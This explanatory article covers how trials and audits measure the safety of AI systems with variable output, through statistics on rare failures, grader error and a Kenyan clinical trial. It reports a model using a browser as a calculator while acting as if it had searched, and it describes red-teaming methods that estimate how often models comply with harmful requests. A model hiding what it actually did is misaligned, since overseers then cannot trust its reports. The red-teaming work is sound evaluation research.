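# Randomised controlled trials and periodic audits of AI systems with unpredictable output

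## Why AI output varies, and what a trial and an audit each measure

Randomised controlled trials and periodic audits are two ways to test whether an AI system with unpredictable output is safe and useful. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people or groups to use a system or go without it, then compares their outcomes. An audit checks the system's outputs, or its developer's safety procedures, against stated criteria, and a periodic audit repeats the check at intervals. Trials come from medicine, while audits take their name from accounting. The case for repeating audits of AI systems draws on the monitoring of medical devices after sale.

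A chatbot can answer one question well and a nearly identical one badly, so a few good answers are weak evidence about the next one. Trials and audits both respond to this problem. "Output variation" here means differences in what an AI system produces across repeated runs, reworded prompts, kinds of input and versions of the system.

### Four sources of output variation

Two colleagues who type the same question about a parking fine into the same chatbot may get different advice. Much of this variation is deliberate. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.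 At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

Even at temperature zero, repeated runs can differ because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers, and the order matters because computers round as they add. For example, 0.1 plus 10<sup>20</sup> rounds to 10<sup>20</sup>, so subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from that token.

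Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the server software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two such rewritten versions took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

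Both birthplaces are correct, and much run-to-run variation is harmless in this way. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, describes sending the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 model twice and getting the same correct answer with differently worded reasoning. Variation matters for safety when some of the answers are acceptable and others are not. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because the system may then give the same wrong answer every time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in models' answers, also relays a statistician's warning that lowering the temperature can bias the measurement itself. An auditor probably does best to test a system at the settings its users get.

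Rewording the input is a second source of variation. One parent writes that a child has had a fever for three days; another reports the same fever with exclamation marks and a joke about lost sleep. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 6,232 clinical scenarios to test how such differences affect three decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs to see someone in person, or needs a test or referral. The study changed the patient's gender or tone in the scenarios and compared five models with ten physicians. On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its agreement fell by 10 percentage points when the tone was more colourful.

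Some rewrites may have changed the medical content as well as the tone, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the physicians' own accuracy changed by less than one point. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well be steadier. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models within a family are less sensitive to a prompt's wording. Where information appears can matter as much as how it is worded. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), models' accuracy on medical exam questions fell sharply when a user claimed to be a medical expert and suggested a wrong answer. When the experimenters moved the mention of an expert into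 the system's standing instructions and left only the wrong suggestion in the user's message, models that reason at length before answering lost almost no accuracy.

The third source of variation is the kind of input. An assistant that summarises a tenancy agreement well may miscount the chairs in a photograph. *HumanSightBench* (2026) splits visual perception into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. No model scored above 45.3% on recognising text content. In an earlier round, before GPT-6 Astra's results were added, all eight models failed 62% of the counting items on every one of three runs. A buyer who needs a system to count things would learn very little from a single average over these abilities.

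Finally, versions change. A prompt that turned receipts into a neat expense table in March may produce a different layout in April, although the app has the same name. Providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name without telling anyone, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and OpenAI attaches a fingerprint to its replies partly so that customers can notice. (Slower change over months, or drift, bears mainly on how often to audit.)

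The best evidence of the size of the problem in current systems comes from Google. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of a seed question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several attempts was enough, they scored 100%. So they were able to answer the questions in every family but did not do so reliably. Among all 18 models,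 the gap between the consistent score and the one-success score ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

Part of the fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A system that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, is right four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.885). These figures don't measure how often systems fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. That makes the exam harder than a random draw of easy questions. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a chatbot only for text would see a different failure rate.

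### What a trial measures

A trial is about people. Its arms are the groups under comparison: one arm uses the system, and the other (the control arm) goes without it or gets the usual service. The outcome is the event or score on which researchers compare the arms, for instance whether a patient recovers within a month. The result is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

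Random assignment allows a causal reading of that difference. If people chose for themselves, those who used a health chatbot might be younger, richer or healthier than those who didn't, and so would have done better anyway. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, explain that randomisation makes such characteristics statistically independent of a person's trial arm, which is necessary for an unbiased estimate of the average effect. They think this reasoning applies fairly directly to AI.

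Doctors who know they are competing with a machine may work harder than usual, and randomisation does not protect against this because the extra effort comes after the random assignment. The choice of outcome can also mislead. As Genin and Grote stress, a diagnostic system is not a treatment. It gives a second opinion, which the doctor may ignore, so researchers are tempted to measure something closer to the system's own output, such as diagnostic accuracy, instead of patients' health. A system that spots more tiny polyps during a colonoscopy looks better on accuracy, but some of those polyps would never have harmed anyone, and the patients may go on to have biopsies and treatment they did not need.

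### What an audit measures

An output audit is about what the system produces. Auditors collect a sample of outputs, and a grader, who may be a person or another AI model, judges each one against a stated criterion. What they estimate is a failure rate, the share of outputs that breach the criterion over a stated mix of inputs:

failure rate = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>

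Here w<sub>i</sub> is the share of inputs of kind i, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the system fails on an input of that kind. For example, a clinic might use a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Probability of failure | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to take a tablet | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Side effects | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
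| Signs of an emergency | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| All questions | 100% | | 1.45% |

The overall failure rate looks reassuring, and the worst category barely affects it. The rate also depends on the mix of questions. If emergency questions rose to 10% of the traffic and questions about tablet times fell to 86%, the failure rate would rise to about 4% even if the chatbot stayed the same. A failure rate therefore describes how a system performs on a particular mix of inputs, and a report that leaves out the mix is hard to use.

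An audit's result depends on the criterion as much as on the mix of cases. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing as the statistical problem of estimating, under uncertainty, how often a deployed system breaks a rule. It also describes a disagreement about the rule itself, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, because its risk scores were equally well calibrated across groups. More data would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard should count.

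A controls audit examines whether a developer's safety procedures exist and work as described. For example, it might check whether the company has a process for handling reports of dangerous answers and whether staff follow it. The audit produces findings about the organisation but does not estimate how often the AI system fails. It also requires access that outsiders rarely have. External researchers can typically only send inputs and look at outputs, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, while regulators and trusted third parties may see documents or logs.

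Suppose the managers of the imaginary clinic accept a failure rate of up to 2%, so the chatbot passes its audit at 1.45%. They also run a trial that measures whether patients take their medicine as prescribed for a month. In the control arm 70% do, compared with only 63% in the chatbot arm. Patients who got a quick reply from the chatbot stopped calling the pharmacist, who used to catch mistakes they had not thought to ask about. Grading more of the chatbot's answers would not have revealed this, because the harm came from a change in what patients did and not from errors in the answers.

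The reverse can also happen. Another chatbot fails 6% of the time, mostly by leaving out warnings that the clinic requires, but it sends a daily reminder, and 78% of its users take their medicine properly. It does well in the trial but poorly in the audit. If the clinic looked only at the trial, it could miss the few patients whom the chatbot wrongly reassured about chest pain, because a handful of bad cases barely changes an average over a thousand people.

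### Where the two proposals came from

The best-known call to test algorithms like medicines is *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* (2021), by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. She asked why companies may release software that decides on loans, jobs and prison sentences without the evidence that a drug maker must produce. One of her examples is an algorithm at Michigan's unemployment agency that falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud.

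Véliz's main argument concerns predictions that make themselves true. If a widely used algorithm rates someone as a poor prospect, employers turn that person down, and their lack of a career then looks like proof that the rating was right. An audit that checked the algorithm's accuracy against its own records would pass it. She proposes splitting job candidates at random into two groups. The algorithm may score everybody, but its decisions apply only in the experimental group, while human assessors decide in the control group. If low-scoring candidates in the control group go on to do well, the algorithm is faulty. She also suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ensure such testing happens.

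The design is sound, but she does not discuss one limit, which is that the control group provides outcomes only for people whom the human assessors chose to hire. She also somewhat overstates what trials can do when she writes that they would reveal whether an AI system predicts from causes or from mere correlations. A trial can show that using the system caused a difference in outcomes, but the system could produce that difference while relying entirely on correlations.

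The case for repeated checks draws on a different part of medical regulation, the monitoring of devices already on the market. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on such a device, but the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such monitoring much. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy group, instead proposes that manufacturers and hospitals voluntarily monitor AI devices whose outputs may vary even when the input is identical. It argues that review before sale cannot catch unpredictability that takes time to appear.

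Under the proposal, testers would rerun the manufacturer's original test set on devices that adapt to new data, at intervals that lengthen as long as the device stays stable. For devices whose output varies by design, as with language models, hospitals would pool figures on errors and safety events from actual use. Paragon Health Institute wants to limit both checks to devices that pose a medium to high risk of harm to patients, so that costs stay low enough for hospitals and manufacturers to take part. Rerunning an old test set is cheap and detects change well, but it doesn't show how a device handles kinds of input that were never in the set.

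### The drug analogy and the first objection to it

AI is compared to drugs because the mechanisms of both are often poorly understood. Doctors prescribe many medicines without fully knowing how they work, and knowledge about drugs often consists of observed associations with little theory to explain them. The same is true of machine learning. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, trace this comparison to a 2019 article by the ethicist Alex John London. Trials have shown which drugs work despite these gaps in knowledge, so perhaps they can do the same for AI.

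An obvious objection is that a drug's composition is fixed, whereas an AI system may respond differently from one minute to the next, and its maker can replace it overnight. Genin and Grote leave open the problem of systems that keep changing after training. They warn that such a system might treat groups of patients fairly throughout its validation and develop a bias afterwards.

The reply is that a trial tests a policy for using a drug, not the molecule alone. Ratti and Zuchowski quote London and his co-author Jonathan Kimmelman as saying that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". A drug helps at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, in certain patients, and clinical research is largely a search for those conditions. Giving the nurses on a ward a particular version of a chatbot, with particular instructions, is also a policy of use. When the nurses follow it, the average result includes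 the effects of lucky and unlucky runs, odd phrasings and the actual mix of questions, so the trial can measure that average without anyone having to explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

This seems right for three of the four sources of variation, provided that later users resemble those in the trial. It works much less well for version changes. Researchers could define the policy as "use whatever version the vendor currently supplies", but the result would then cover only the updates that arrived during the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski accept that the method used for drugs must be adapted for AI. They want developers to record the conditions under which a system has proved reliable, including its intended users, hardware, software and input data, so that a hospital can compare its own conditions with those.

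Genin and Grote go further and argue that a better average outcome is not enough. Researchers should also find out how the system changed what doctors did, because it affects patients through institutions and procedures, whereas a drug acts through the body. If a trial shows that patients did better because a chatbot sent urgent cases to a doctor sooner, auditors will know which outputs to grade first in the next version.

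## How many people or outputs it takes to find a rare failure

The imaginary clinic's managers approved a chatbot with a failure rate of 1.45%. In practice, they could only estimate that rate by grading a sample of the chatbot's answers, and a different sample would give a somewhat different rate. The sample size they need depends mainly on how rare the failure is, and for the most serious failures it is often too large to be practical.

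### Confidence intervals and power

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty of an estimate as a range. When auditors grade n independent outputs and a share p of them fail, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For example, 20 failures in 1,000 answers give a rate of 2% and a 95% interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. If the auditors drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many answers, because n is under a square root. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score on a test of a language model. Other sciences do this routinely, but AI developers mostly did not at the time.

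Researchers usually test whether the difference between two arms of a trial is statistically significant, which normally means that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. If a system has no effect, chance still produces a significant difference in about one trial in 20. Power is the probability of a significant result when the system has an effect of a stated size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing an effect of that size.

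### What a clean sample allows

The interval formula breaks down when no output fails. With p = 0 the interval has no width, as though the auditors had proved that the chatbot never errs. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If each output fails independently with probability p, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

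(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 outputs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3%, and it takes 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

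The rule assumes that the outputs are drawn independently from the system's answers to real users' questions, and that the grader misses no failures. It doesn't apply to answers to a hundred questions that a vendor wrote for a demonstration. A sample with no failures is also evidence only about the period it came from, which is one reason Vadlamani and colleagues want monitoring to continue between audits.

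### How many people a trial needs

Trials need far larger numbers, because some patients come to harm with or without the chatbot and researchers have to detect a difference between two uncertain rates. If the rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

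The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose that 0.3% of patients suffer serious harm under usual care and 0.4% would with a chatbot. The term in square brackets is then about 0.007 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each arm needs about 55,000 people. In that trial, researchers would expect about 164 harmed patients in the control arm and 219 in the chatbot arm. Chance typically moves the gap between those counts by about 20 in either direction, so the trial would usually detect an expected gap of 55.

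The squared difference in the denominator makes small effects very expensive to find:

| Serious harm under usual care | Serious harm with the chatbot | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 2,600 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 55,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.35% | 203,000 |

These figures use the conventional 5% limit on false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a limit of 0.5% for novel claims about what AI causes. Under that limit, the trial with 55,000 people per arm would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the rise to 0.4%, and restoring that chance to 80% would take about 93,000 people per arm. The stricter limit makes sense for a claim that a system helps people, but it seems less wise for a claim that it hurts them, because missing a real harm may do much more damage than raising a false alarm.

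Many trials also need cluster randomisation. A clinician who has a chatbot for some patients may apply what it suggests to the others, so researchers assign all of a clinician's patients to the same arm. Patients of one clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and each extra patient therefore adds less information than a patient of someone else would. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. With m patients per clinician, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

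design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. The trial now needs about 103,000 patients per arm, or 1,150 clinicians. Each extra patient of the same clinician adds less information than the last. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients can never provide more information than 100 independent patients, however many take part.

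### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose a company runs a trial with 2,000 people per arm, and six people suffer serious harm under usual care and eight with the chatbot. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the chatbot is as safe as usual care. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.27 to +0.47 percentage points, and at the upper end the chatbot would more than double the rate of serious harm. A trial of this size has only about an 8% chance of detecting a true rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, so a non-significant result was likely even if the chatbot did cause that much extra harm.

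A non-inferiority margin fixes this by reversing the burden of proof. Before the trial, its designers agree on the largest increase in harm they will tolerate, and they accept the system only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. A small trial then counts against the system, because its interval is too wide to fit below the margin. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the company's trial fails, since its interval reaches 0.47.

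If the true rate of harm is 0.3% in both arms, a trial needs about 47,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the AI system raises the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Widening this margin to 0.3 points cuts the number to about 5,200 per arm, but a system could then pass while doubling the rate of serious harm. Choosing the margin therefore requires a judgement, not a statistical calculation, about how much added harm is acceptable.

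*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission. This makes the two arms more alike, so a trial that looks for a benefit is likely to miss it. A non-inferiority trial can instead miss a harm and pass a bad system.

### Spreading a sample over different inputs

Auditors can find rare failures with far fewer outputs than these figures suggest if they know where a system is likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of the questions to the clinic's chatbot concern children's doses, and that it gets half of those wrong and answers everything else correctly. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. The probability that a random sample of 300 answers contains no failures is 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or 22%. If auditors instead sample 30 answers about children's doses, the probability of finding no failures is 0.5<sup>30</sup>,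 about one in a billion.

In stratified sampling, auditors draw a set number of outputs from each kind of input, then weight each kind's failure rate by its share of real traffic. If questions about children's doses make up 1% of traffic and 15 of the 30 sampled answers fail, this kind adds 1% × 50% = 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.7 points. But if nobody thinks to separate children's doses from adults', the fault is as hard to find as it would be without stratification.

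Auditors also have to choose between grading new inputs and rerunning old ones. Miller splits the variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts. With n inputs and K runs of each:

variance = (variance between inputs + average variance within an input / K) / n

Running the same inputs again reduces only the second part of the variance, whereas adding new inputs reduces both. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while asking twice as many questions once each cuts it by half with the same number of outputs. Repeating the same questions can never cut the variance by more than two thirds.

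Measurements on real models favour new inputs even more strongly. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The design effect applies here too, with runs replacing patients and problems replacing clinicians. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so five runs have a design effect of about 4, and 495 runs carry roughly as much information as 125 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the confidence interval half as wide as it should be.

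Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats may matter more in products that use higher temperatures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same general pattern, with differences between items explaining about 80% of the variance. Making every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation that used all the available items first and then varied the wording of the prompt. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) also planned how to divide a fixed total of 1,100 outputs between tasks and repeats. Their method narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling.

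Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new problem with a checked answer costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating one output. A medical scenario that a physician has to write probably costs far more than that. An auditor also needs to run some inputs at least twice to learn how much the answers vary.

New inputs have to be independent of each other, though. Some tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this type, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating every question as independent. An auditor who takes 20 questions from each of 50 patient records should therefore not count them as 1,000 independent tests.

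Miller advises auditors to use the same questions when comparing two versions of a system. If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without adding questions.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

All the calculations so far assume a grader that makes no mistakes. With rare failures, even a good grader can give a badly wrong rate. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs are failures, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%:

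| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 3.9% of the outputs, nearly four times the true failure rate, and about three quarters of its flags are false. It wrongly flags only 3% of acceptable outputs, but there are 99 times as many acceptable outputs as failures.

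If auditors know the two error rates, they can work backwards. The flagged share is the sum of correct and false flags:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* does in a few lines, gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

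In the example this is (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.01, the correct 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders. They estimate the two error rates from outputs that people have also judged, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval.

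When failures are rare, that extra uncertainty can be larger than the failure rate itself. If the auditors believe the specificity is 97% but it is really 96%, the formula returns a failure rate of 2.1%, about twice the true rate. If it is really 98%, the formula returns a rate below zero. If they measured the specificity on 200 acceptable outputs, then by Lee and colleagues' reasoning the interval around a corrected rate of 1% would run from zero to about 3.7%, no matter how many outputs the AI grader had judged.

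A real grader has the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, close to the figures in the example. The specificity is based on only 94 pairs, three of which it got wrong, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 9%. That may be good enough for estimating the rate of something common, but it is far too imprecise for measuring a failure rate of 1%.

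For rare failures, it is probably better to have people check every flagged output. In the example, they would read 387 outputs instead of 10,000 and discard the 297 false alarms. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 100. The auditors would still need enough known failures to measure the sensitivity, and these are scarce when a system rarely fails.

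The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same from one system to the next, which may not be true. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures the grader's quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one grader scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 when marking another's. In one comparison from the case study, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Auditors who check a system every few months should therefore retest their grader on each new version.

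### Failures too rare to sample

Developers with access to real conversations can learn a lot from direct sampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the counts gave a predicted rate for each kind.

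After the release of GPT-5.4, they also searched about 700,000 real replies for kinds of misbehaviour not on their list. They assumed the search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that basis, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. The rule of three gives about one in 233,000, but it applies only if a single instance is enough for detection, and one odd reply among 700,000 is easy to overlook.

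Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real product, which a larger sample would not have fixed. They also consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would take 30 million. They suggest stratified sampling that favours risky conversations, followed by a correction for the skew.

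Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A model may refuse a dangerous request on almost every run and still comply occasionally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of the bad behaviour separately for each question, then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows.

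They transform each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst question in 100 fails once in 100 million runs, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 runs. The exponent has halved, from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the pattern holds, the worst in 10,000 will fail once in 100 runs, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten.

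Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. In most of these tests they could measure very small probabilities because they calculated the chance of one particular harmful reply directly from the model's token probabilities. The method assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, and attackers who adapt to a model's refusals would break that assumption. The method also relies on only ten scores, so an unlucky test set can distort the forecast.

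Without that shortcut, estimating a small failure probability for a single question can take thousands of runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe copy that gives harmful replies far more often, and they sample from the copy. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

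estimated failure probability = average of [(probability under the original / probability under the copy) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)]

If the copy gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each such reply from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 of these replies in 500 samples would give an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of about this size. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 outputs without a failure just to set an upper bound of one in 10,000.

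Their results also show when it is worth repeating a request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. With one run at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 runs of each request at temperature 1, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Testing new requests is a more efficient way to estimate the average failure rate, but only repeated runs can show whether a particular request will eventually get a harmful answer.

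Wording also mattered. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that to 19%. Auditors who measure a single wording precisely may therefore learn little about the risk in real use. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and few outside auditors have that access.

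*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a dangerous reply using only prompts and replies. The method scores a batch of replies for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst scores, generates similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last batch that is severe enough to count as dangerous. If three stages each keep the worst tenth and 20% of the last batch is dangerous, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. In tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method took as few as 200 replies.

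Those tests covered excessively long replies and, for the open models, endless repetition. Both vary in severity, so the search can move step by step towards worse cases, which it could not do with a yes-or-no criterion. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. An outside auditor who can only grade replies as acceptable or not would have to use large stratified samples, or run each question hundreds of times and extrapolate as Jones and colleagues do.

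## Randomised trials in clinics, schools and public services

Few trials of AI systems come near the tens of thousands of people that a study of rare harm requires. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed reports of 73 trials in medicine and found a median of 100 participants. If nobody in an arm of 50 people comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The largest trial in the review had 2,671 participants. A Kenyan trial that came out after the review's search ended enrolled 9,691.

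### The Kenyan trial

Clinical officers do most of the daily work in the Kenyan clinics. They hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior doctor to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI advice helped them. The trial ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. As an officer filled in a patient's electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sent the entries, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It then displayed the model's advice beside a signal that was green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for a critical concern. Officers received the advice without having to ask for it and could ignore it.

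The trial's statistician randomly assigned 103 officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. This is cluster randomisation, because a patient's trial group depended on which officer treated them.

Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, research assistants screened 17,626 patients and enrolled 9,691, of whom 9,347 entered the main analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. The research assistants telephoned each patient on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six independently judged every reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which arm the patient was in, so their opinions of AI could not easily influence the count.

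Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). The raw odds ratio, which for rare events is close to the AI arm's failure rate divided by the control arm's, was 1.08, slightly worse with AI. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests fewer failures with AI, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no difference.

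The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two arms drew their patients from different clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm but under 9% of those in the control arm. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, then the raw totals partly compare clinics with each other. An invented trial in two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

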